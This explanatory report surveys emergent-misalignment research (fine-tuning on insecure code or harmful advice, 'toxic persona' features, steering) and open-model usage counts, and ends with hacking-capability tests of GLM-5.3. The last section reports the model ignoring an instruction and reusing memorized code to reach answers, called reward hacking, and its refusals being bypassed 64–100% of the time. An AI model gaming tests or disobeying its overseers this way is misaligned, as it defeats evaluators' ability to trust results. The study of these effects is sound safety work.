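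Betley and colleagues had another model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026).

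*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't appear when the training examples contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to cause the effect. The model plausibly learned something from answers that put an unsuspecting user at risk.

Betley and colleagues did not need weights for their work on GPT-4o. They uploaded their examples to OpenAI's service and questioned the resulting model. The Qwen result was weaker, but other researchers could keep that model and examine its internals. Drake and Eberstadt, at Oxford, repeated the Qwen experiment and found a rate of 6.6% (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%), which is consistent with the original.

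### Smaller models and failed replications

A 32-billion-parameter model is inconvenient for a group with one or two chips, so Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest setup that would still show emergent misalignment. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Turner's group found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and reached a rate of 40% in a 14-billion-parameter model whose answers were still 99% coherent.

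They also reduced how much of the model they trained. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. (In practice the correction is also multiplied by a constant.) The number $r$ is the rank. With $d$ at 5,000, the full matrix has 25 million numbers, but a rank-1 correction has only 10,000. Turner and colleagues could produce the effect with a rank-1 correction to a single matrix, which gave later researchers a very small change to study.

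Turner and colleagues trained their models on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, which is much closer to the test questions than code is. The 40% rate therefore doesn't mean that small models are more susceptible than GPT-4o.

Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested the original insecure-code recipe on 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, and counted the effect only if the insecure version was significantly more misaligned. The effect appeared in both runs of the experiment for only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and in one of the two runs for another three. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became more misaligned. Some of this increase probably reflected the training task itself, since many of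 their test questions concern harm and human safety.

Other attempts have been even less successful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models that found a rate well under 1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but largely because the good and bad examples had different lengths. When the lengths were matched, the models could switch back and forth between aligned and misaligned. The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on the model, the training data and the test, so a single percentage for "emergent misalignment" doesn't mean much.

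Schreiber and Goldstein also saved a checkpoint every five training steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of 40, before it showed any significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs with the effect, they could stop early enough to avoid it and still keep at least 90% of the task. ("Avoid" here means that the difference between the secure and insecure versions was not statistically significant, so a small effect could remain.)

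They couldn't try this on GPT-4o because OpenAI's service returned only the final model. Instead, they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

### The search for an internal cause

These experiments show when the effect appears, but not what changes inside the model. To find that out, researchers have to read the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-4o. They worked at OpenAI, so they had access to the model's weights.

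They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler parts. If $h$ is the list of activations at one layer for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction known as a feature, and $a_i$ measures how active that feature is. Training forces nearly all the $a_i$ to zero for any one token, so each feature tends to correspond to something a person can recognize, such as sarcasm.

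Wang and colleagues then worked in three steps:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad examples, and measured how much the average activity of each of 2.1 million features changed. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had increased.
2. They tested whether those features affected behavior by steering the model, which means replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d_i$ as it writes. A positive $\alpha$ adds the feature and a negative one subtracts it. Ten features stood out for making the original model misbehave when added and misaligned versions behave better when subtracted.
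3. They read the texts in which those ten features were most active.

The researchers called the strongest feature the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active in speech by morally questionable characters. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to write insecure code, so strengthening the villain character reduces the training loss but also makes the villain's other behaviors more likely.

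The feature may also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

Outside researchers couldn't check OpenAI's finding on GPT-4o, but they could test for it in open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Afterwards, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned. In all four, features linked to sarcasm, manipulation and "jailbreaks" (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) became more active, while those linked to refusing and to acting as an assistant became less active. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's finding wasn't peculiar to GPT-4o.

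Drake and Eberstadt tested the cause differently, by adding a misalignment direction from one Qwen2.5 model to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing a misaligned model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

The training method also affected the results. On insecure code, low-rank LoRA produced a misalignment rate of 3.4% in Qwen2.5-32B, while full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, produced only 0.3%. Steering a model away from the direction *during* full fine-tuning on bad medical advice roughly doubled misalignment, from about 24% to 50%. A developer who suppressed the direction to prevent misalignment could therefore make it worse.

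The steps in this research needed different kinds of access:

| Step | Could outsiders do it through OpenAI's service? | What they did with open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tune on insecure code and ask unrelated questions | Yes | Repeated it on models that others can download |
| Use secure code as a control | Yes | The same |
| Test the model partway through training | No, Schreiber and Goldstein got only the final model | Saved a checkpoint every five steps |
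| Compare LoRA with full fine-tuning | No | Ran both on the same data |
| Find features and steer with them | No, though OpenAI's staff could | Repeated the analysis on four models |
| Trace a feature to the pretraining text | No | Searched a substitute collection of text |

Meta, Alibaba and Google released the weights of the four models but not the pretraining data, so Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents from an open collection for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. These documents were often about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on them didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. This makes it less clear that filtering such stories out of the training data would prevent the problem, though the experiment tested only fine-tuning, not pretraining.

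### Gemma Scope

Vetter and colleagues could use existing autoencoders instead of training their own. For the Llama and Qwen models they used a set published by other researchers, and for the Gemma models they used Gemma Scope and its successor, both from Google DeepMind.

In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. The set covers every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025 for the Gemma 3 family. Training an autoencoder requires running the model over a huge amount of text and storing or processing its activations, so a published set saves a university group a great deal of computing.

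Vetter and colleagues used the autoencoders for Gemma 3 to find a feature that is active when users try to talk the model into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Adding this feature to a well-behaved version of the 27-billion-parameter model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. In Gemma 2, subtracting a different feature from misaligned models reduced their rate of misaligned answers to nearly 1%.

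Strong steering can damage a model in general, so the researchers also tested 50 features per model, chosen at random from those that had changed most. These almost never caused coherent misalignment, with averages of at most 0.2%, compared with 2% to 5% for the features picked by meaning. Those averages are for Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, so the comparison is less direct for the 62% result. Only about a fifth of the hand-picked features worked at all, because a feature's label is a guess about what it does.

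### Pythia's checkpoints

Gemma Scope helps researchers examine a finished model. EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 to help them study how a model changes during pretraining. Pythia has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Half were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and the other half on a copy with duplicates removed. Within each half, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of each model, starting with its random initial weights.

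Biderman and colleagues, who built Pythia, compared what a model could do at each point in training with the text it had been trained on so far. They counted how often the terms in arithmetic and trivia questions had appeared in that text. Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters started to do better on questions whose terms had appeared more often, but only after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Smaller models mostly never showed this pattern.

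The Pythia models are now mainly of historical interest, since they are much weaker than current models and OLMo 3 offers data and checkpoints for a newer one. But the same approach of comparing checkpoints with training data could help researchers study emergent misalignment. They could look for a toxic persona feature in successive checkpoints and see what data the model was being trained on when the feature appeared.

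### Hardware and the gap to frontier systems

The largest open-weight models are hard to run, and training one further can take several times as much memory as running it. Most of the open models in the CSET study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for one chip or a modest cluster. Drake and Eberstadt could use at most eight Nvidia H100 chips, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and the largest model they could train with both of their methods had 32 billion parameters.

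Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (the direction in which to change it), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the training program keeps. A model with 32 billion parameters therefore needs about 512 gigabytes, and one with 70 billion needs about 1,120. LoRA needs the gradients and averages only for its small correction, so Drake and Eberstadt could run it on a single desktop-class chip. But DeepSeek-V3.1's weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so they wouldn't fit on the eight H100s even before training. Groups with enough money can rent more chips, but few universities can do so routinely.

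Safety researchers, like scientists generally, tend to work with much smaller models than developers are building. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a recent benchmark for emergent misalignment, covers eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models because LoRA affects them differently, which would make comparisons difficult. It therefore tests a weaker model from Meta and from Mistral instead of each company's best.

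It is hard to say how well results from small models apply to frontier systems. Features like the toxic persona appeared both in GPT-4o and in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which is encouraging. But Schreiber and Goldstein saw the insecure-code effect consistently only above 200 billion parameters, so a group that tested just an 8-billion-parameter model might have concluded that the effect didn't exist. They are cautious about this pattern because it is based on very few large models and an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and current closed models are far more capable.

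### Deeper access without published weights

A laboratory could let outsiders study its best models without releasing the weights, an arrangement known as structured access. Wang and colleagues' method mostly requires reading the activations at one layer and adding a direction to them. A company could do both on its own computers and send back the results. As a smaller improvement, Schreiber and Goldstein recommend that fine-tuning services provide intermediate checkpoints.

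This would solve two of the problems above, since researchers could examine a frontier system directly and wouldn't need the hardware to run it. Miller and colleagues agree that developers could offer much more through their interfaces, but think companies have good commercial reasons not to. Detailed access to a model's internals could help a competitor work out how it was made.

Researchers would also depend on the company's decisions. OpenAI changed its fine-tuning service twice during Miller and colleagues' study, and one change cut the data limit from one gigabyte to 512 megabytes. Anyone who wanted to repeat an experiment would need the company to keep offering the same model and the same access.

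## Counts of papers, downloads and code copies

The CSET study showed what researchers do with weights, but it covered only 258 papers, most of them highly cited. Other groups have searched millions of articles by computer, or counted downloads and copies of code, to find out how common open-weight models are in research as a whole. These counts are much larger, but a download or a mention in a paper is not the same as a piece of research.

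### How Dunivin counted papers

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21.3 million full-text articles for the names of 98 families of language models. A family is a line of models such as Qwen, Llama or GPT, with all its versions. About 340,000 articles contained a possible match, and Dunivin then removed those that hadn't used the model in their research:

1. Some names have other meanings. "Solar" usually refers to energy from the sun, not to the language model SOLAR. For names like this, a classifier (here a small language model trained to sort passages into categories) judged whether the passage was about the language model. This left about 221,000 articles.
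2. Authors often name models they didn't use. "We evaluated Llama on three benchmarks" reports use, but "prior work evaluated Llama" doesn't. A second classifier separated the two. Dunivin hid the model's name from it, so that it couldn't assume that a popular model had been used. About 179,000 articles remained.
3. Many articles include a statement about help from AI, usually with polishing the text. A third classifier removed these statements, which left about 167,000 articles.

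Of these, 157,446 came out between January 2023 and June 2026. Dunivin first checked DeepSeek-V4-Flash against 150 passages that people had labelled, and it agreed with them about 92% of the time. Dunivin then had it label 1,500 passages to train the second classifier, which agreed with DeepSeek's labels 89% of the time. These agreement rates are good enough for broad trends, but not for differences of a percentage point or two.

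About 40% of the papers used a single family. Dunivin concentrates on these, because a paper that compares ten models will probably include some open ones anyway, while a researcher who uses only one family has had to choose. The shares for the first half of 2026 were:

| Model family | Papers using one family (%) | Papers using several (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT (closed) | 44.2 | 64.6 |
| Qwen | 22.0 | 62.1 |
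| Llama | 8.6 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek | 3.0 | 26.2 |
| Mistral | 0.8 | 12.1 |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0 | 87.2 |

In 2023, GPT models accounted for 80.9% of papers involving only one model family. Llama's share peaked at 12.0% in 2025 and then fell, and Mistral's also fell. So the latest growth in open-weight use comes mainly from Chinese models.

### Open science or Chinese models?

Dunivin then tested whether researchers at Chinese institutions were more likely to choose open weights, using the 48,129 single-family papers for which the country of the first or last author was known. After adjustment for publication date and research field, papers from Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using an open-weight model. If 30% of other papers used one, for example, those odds would correspond to 49% of papers from Chinese institutions, about 1.6 times the share.

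The difference comes entirely from Chinese models. By 2026, the adjusted share of papers using a Chinese open-weight model was 37.1% at Chinese institutions and 9.2% among papers with no visible link to China. For other open-weight models, the shares were 15.0% and 18.5%. Dunivin argues that if openness attracted researchers, Chinese institutions would also use more of the other open models, and concludes that science isn't turning towards openness in general. Researchers are choosing particular models, for reasons that probably include price, performance, language and what their colleagues use.

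The decline of Llama and Mistral supports this conclusion, but Dunivin acknowledges that the study can't show why anyone chose Qwen. A researcher who needed weights for fine-tuning might well pick Qwen as the best open model of the right size, and the counts don't distinguish this researcher from one who picked it because it was cheap. The shift also extends beyond China. Papers from Chinese institutions account for 44% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023, but papers with no visible link to China account for another 40%.

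Missing data make the comparison between countries less certain. Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone. Open-weight papers lacked a known country more often than others, which helps explain why their 2026 share is 35.8% among papers with a known country and 44.0% in the full sample. The true gap between Chinese and other institutions is wider than the estimate if most of the Qwen papers without a known country came from China, and narrower if most came from elsewhere.

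### The MIT study of foundation models

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, counted papers that cite foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people can reuse for many tasks. The category includes language models as well as models for classifying images or analysing proteins. The MIT team listed 1,629 foundation models released by 2024 and found 522,248 papers that cited them. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to classify each citation, based on the surrounding sentences, by whether the paper mentioned the model as background, used it unchanged, or customised it by training it further.

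This step matters because most papers that cite a model don't use it. Over the last five years of the data, counting citations alone would have overstated adoption (use or customisation) by 160%. But because a single sentence is enough to count a paper as an adopter, small errors add up. In a hand-checked sample, GPT-4.1 mini misclassified 4.6% of background citations as adoption. If errors are independent, a paper with ten background citations has about a 38% chance of at least one such error. Trišović and colleagues estimated the number of these false positives and lowered their totals to account for them. Dunivin also counts a paper based on a single passage, so similar errors could inflate Dunivin's figures.

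Open models made up 78% of the models that scientists adopted from 2019 onwards. Researchers customised the model in 40% of open-model adoptions, compared with 18% for closed models. Easier access to the weights probably explains part of this difference. However, people who already plan to retrain a model have a good reason to choose an open one, so the 22-point difference doesn't measure how much customisation the open releases caused.

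Use of closed models grew by 423% a year from 2020 through 2023, compared with 24% for open models. Over three years, use of closed models rose roughly 143-fold, while use of open models roughly doubled. Closed models could grow that much only because they started from a very small base, and open models still accounted for the large majority of use.

The team also compared the sizes of the models scientists adopted and the models developers built. In 2015, the average model adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average model built. By 2024, the average model built was 6.9 times larger than the average model adopted. The distributions show the same gap, so it is not only the result of a few enormous models distorting the average. Nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of those built had at least a billion.

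Papers that used larger models had more citations, about 1.2 times as many for each tenfold increase in parameters. Trišović and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that small models hold scientists back. It could equally be because well-funded groups can afford bigger models and have other advantages.

### Why 78% and 44% can't be compared

Someone who read the MIT study and then Dunivin's might think that open models had fallen from 78% to 44% of research use. In fact, Dunivin found that open-weight use rose from 12.8% in 2023 to 35.8% in 2026 in the sample with known countries. The two studies measured different things:

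| | Trišović and colleagues | Dunivin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | All foundation models, with image models making up 62% of use | Language models only |
| Period of the headline figure | Adoptions since 2019 | January to June 2026 |
| How a paper enters the count | It cites the paper that introduced the model | It names the model anywhere in the text |
| What the percentage is a share of | All adoptions | Papers using a single model family |

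The image models probably account for much of the gap. Scientists have used open ones such as ResNet for years, so a count that includes them will show a high open share even if most people working with text use GPT. Counting citations may also miss closed models more often than open ones, because a company can launch a product without publishing a paper, and many authors name ChatGPT without citing one.

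The trends in the two studies are easier to reconcile. Closed models grew faster up to 2023, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT. Open-weight language models gained ground afterwards, when more good ones were available.

### Downloads from Hugging Face

Download counts are available daily, while articles take months to appear. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Qwen models had 942.1 million downloads and Llama models had 476.0 million. Of the fine-tuned models and other adaptations uploaded in February 2026, 69% were built on Qwen and 11% on Llama.

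Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) reports that Chinese models less than a year old had more downloads than those from any other country, and credits R1 with setting off their growth. R1 probably helped, but Lambert and Brand date Qwen's rise to the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024, four months before R1.

A download in these figures is any request for a model's files. If a company's automatic software tests fetch a small Qwen model 50 times a day, they add 1,500 downloads a month without anyone doing research. A university that downloads the same model once and shares it with 200 students adds only one download. Bots inflate the totals further, while cloud companies that keep their own copies reduce them.

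Small models are the most affected, because programmers like to use them for testing. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters receive about three-quarters of all downloads, and Qwen has many such models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded 32.9 million times, about as many as all the models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax combined. When Lambert and Brand compared models only with others of similar size, the large models that stood out were American. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size, while DeepSeek-V3.2 had far fewer than expected.

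The download data exclude unusual spikes up to July 2025 but include them from August onwards. Chinese models overtook American ones in late July, and their lead then grew from 23 million downloads to 428 million in the unfiltered months. The change in method affects every developer, so it can't explain the whole lead, but it may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

Counts of adapted models are better evidence of actual work, because someone has to train and upload each one. These counts still needed cleaning, because a spike in June 2024 turned out to be mostly spam.

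### Forks on GitHub

GitHub is the main website for sharing code, and a fork is a copy of someone else's project in a user's own account. *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) plots the forks of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 over the first 31 days after each release, counting each user once per project. The curves show early interest in R1 but not how much research followed, because people often fork a project and never open it again, and a fork of R1 didn't include the training code.

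Jin and colleagues' main experiment concerns American policy rather than R1. They examined four events between August 2022 and December 2024, three of which tightened controls on exports of advanced chips or related technology. After these events, weekly forks per language-model project rose by an average of 0.143 among users they linked to China and 0.012 among those they linked to the United States. They conclude that the controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models.

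The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the team guessed users' locations from the time of day they made their forks. It assigned forks made up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If those hours are in Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, this method counts a fork made at 10 a.m. in New York as Chinese, along with most forks made during the European working day.

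Jin and colleagues also report that Chinese and American researchers adopt Chinese models at broadly similar rates, which seems to contradict Dunivin. But Jin and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts and didn't separate use from mention, so Dunivin's result is more reliable. They also searched American patents and found almost no references to Qwen or DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies mention these models in papers. They suggest that legal and political caution affects what companies disclose. If so, a low count in patents doesn't mean companies aren't using the models.

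Even an accurate share can mislead if the total is growing quickly. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) estimates traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% to 23% of that traffic, but their use rose nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 to 13.19 trillion tokens a week. Most of this traffic is probably commercial, so it is weak evidence about research, but the number of Llama papers could likewise be stable or growing while their share falls.

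### If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen

Among the 2026 papers that used a single model family and chose an open-weight one, half used Qwen, so a large body of research depends on one company continuing to release its models. Taboga points out that open-weight models are expensive products that companies release for strategic reasons. Those reasons can change, as they did at Meta when it made Muse Spark a closed model.

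If Alibaba stopped releasing open-weight models, researchers could still use the ones they had already downloaded, and many projects would be barely affected at first. Trišović and colleagues found that scientists typically use foundation models that are at least three years old by the time their papers appear.

Research on language models themselves would suffer sooner. A training method that improves a 2026 model may not improve one from 2028, and researchers would need newer weights to test that. Small models would be the hardest to replace. Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes, including several that run on a single chip, while DeepSeek's most popular models are very large. University groups would probably turn to Google's Gemma, the smaller Mistral models, gpt-oss or OLMo.

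Researchers have changed their default model quickly before. Llama's share of new adaptations fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026 as people moved to Qwen, which they preferred. If Qwen were discontinued, they would have to move to models they had passed over, and the amount of research lost would depend on how good those models were.

When research relies this heavily on one model family, a peculiarity of that family can affect hundreds of papers at once, as the test questions that leaked into Qwen2.5's training data probably did.

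### What would have happened without the releases

None of these studies shows how much research the open releases made possible. A count of papers that used Qwen includes some that would have been written anyway, because without Qwen some researchers would have used Llama or paid for GPT. Others would have dropped the project. The counts can also miss some of a release's influence. For example, a group that learned GRPO from DeepSeek's papers and applied it to a private model would not be counted as a user of an open-weight model.

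Researchers could better estimate the effect of releasing weights by comparing topics before and after a major release. Some work on reasoning models, such as steering their activations, requires weights, while other work needs only prompts. Suppose that after the release of R1, papers of the first kind rose from 100 to 180 a month and papers of the second kind from 100 to 140. The estimated effect of the weights would be the difference between the two increases, or 40 papers a month. This assumes that both kinds would otherwise have grown by the same amount, which is doubtful for R1 because OpenAI's o1 had already drawn attention to reasoning. Repeating the comparison for many releases on different dates would make it more convincing. Dunivin's classifiers could find the papers, and CSET's categories could sort them by whether they needed weights.

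A randomized trial would provide stronger evidence still. A developer that planned to publish a model could invite research groups to apply for the weights six months early and choose among them by lottery. The other groups would use the same model through an interface, with the same computing budget, so that only access to the weights would differ. Independent reviewers would compare the two sets of groups' work, including how many projects they completed and how many of their results other people could reproduce. If 20% of the groups without the weights and 35% of those with them finished an interpretability project in those six months, the trial would need about 140 groups on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

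Leaks could ruin such a trial, and the leak of Meta's first Llama model suggests that they are likely. The groups without weights could also learn from the other groups' early papers, which would make the effect look smaller. Because every group could still download older open models, the trial would measure the value of one more release, not the value of having open-weight models at all.

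## Tests of dangerous capability and of safeguards

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take them back or see how anyone uses them. The main safety objection to publishing weights is therefore that a capable model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Researchers assess this danger by testing what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Much of this work in 2026 has been about hacking, and the most closely studied open-weight model is GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI).

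### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would keep the weights private for another two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

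Z.ai also published test scores, which eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* compares with those of Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos 5. Some of the tests require the model to produce an exploit, code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym | Find known security flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
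| ExploitBench | Build exploits for known browser flaws | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Develop attacks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, since they can often repair one without building a full attack on it. Z.ai also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux.

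In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says that it built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2, which it released in June, and that the model's hacking ability grew faster than it expected. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks, so the company was trying to improve this ability. The improvement came from two months of further training on the same base, so tests of GLM-5.2 would not have revealed it.

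### Anthropic's exploit tests

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Part of the evidence comes from ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets partial credit for progress through five levels, and at the top level it can run any command on the target system (The Decoder, *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*).

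Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). These rates are too close to show which model is better at producing exploits.

The 410 attempts were presumably ten at each of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.3 might have exploited five flaws every time and the other 36 never, or it might have reached the same number of successes by exploiting every flaw about once in ten attempts. In the second case, an attacker could eventually exploit almost any of the flaws by running the model repeatedly. Repeated attempts are practical in this field because a program can check whether an exploit works.

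GLM-5.3's relative standing also depends on whether it is compared with Mythos Preview, which dates from April, or with the stronger Mythos 5. In Carnegie Mellon's tests, Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 out of 16 points, or about 60%, when it worked alone. If Z.ai's 54.4% is also a share of the available points, GLM-5.3 scored a little below Mythos Preview and far below Mythos 5.

On a second benchmark, which Anthropic keeps in-house, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 randomly selected tasks. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed all of them. With only four successes, the true rate could be from about 1% to 10%.

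Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model to look for unreported flaws. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's time and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These demonstrations don't give a success rate, and because security specialists ran them, they don't show how far someone without that training would have got.

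Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, which is a good reason to check them. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheaper competitor, and evidence that open release is dangerous supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos. Other researchers can rerun the GLM-5.3 half of the ExploitBench comparison because the weights and the benchmark are public, but few have the access to Mythos needed to repeat the other half.

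The closest thing to an outside check is a 17 September assessment by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI as calling GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. CAISI also placed the model about four months behind the leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. This agrees well with Anthropic's result, because GLM-5.3 came out four months after the model it nearly matched. CAISI doesn't sell models, but as a US government body it isn't a neutral judge of Chinese technology.

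### Irregular's tests and remembered code

Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran Z.ai's GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based partly on real incidents. Each had several stages, so the model had to choose a route, recover from failures and use what it gained at one stage to reach the next. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of the 13 at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but The Straits Times cautions that the two sets of tests were not identical.

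Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs whose transcripts Irregular reviewed, code that the model had reproduced from memory contributed to the success. A model that has memorized the original program can compare it with the altered one and find the lines that changed. This is a form of contamination, and cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it, because the code is already in the weights.

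Defenders worry most about flaws that nobody knows about. These are part of the original program, so remembering the original gives no clue to them, and a test with planted flaws may exaggerate how well a model would find them. In some runs the remembered code provided an early hint, but in others it only supported what the model had already found, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that four-fifths of the successes were false. Closed models also used remembered code in Irregular's tests, so it may not distort comparisons between them and GLM-5.3 very much.

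In another set of tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking and warns that a test that checks only the answer would miss it.

### What a sandbox test leaves out

All these tests took place in sandboxes, isolated computers where an attack can't harm anyone. A real company may have staff who notice unusual activity and cut off the intruder. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that simulated networks used by the UK government had no such defenders. A model that tries every attack it can without hiding its activity can do well on those networks but fail quickly against a real company.

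The Decoder notes that ExploitBench doesn't measure whether a model can find new flaws or turn an exploit into a finished weapon. The benchmark also leaves out choosing a target, getting the exploit to it, and profiting from the result without being caught. These omissions can make a model seem more dangerous than it is, but sandbox scores can also be too low if the testers use fewer attempts or worse supporting software than a determined attacker would. Nobody can work out the net error from the scores alone.

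### Safeguards in a downloaded model

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai added one system to screen risky requests to GLM-5.3 and another to monitor the model's work, and it trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The two systems run outside the model, so a person who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals and can run the model without the other safeguards.

Those refusals were weak. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic ran this comparison between a rival's model and its own models, whose safeguards it had designed. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 independently and didn't need to bypass any safeguards, because the published version refused none of its offensive tasks.

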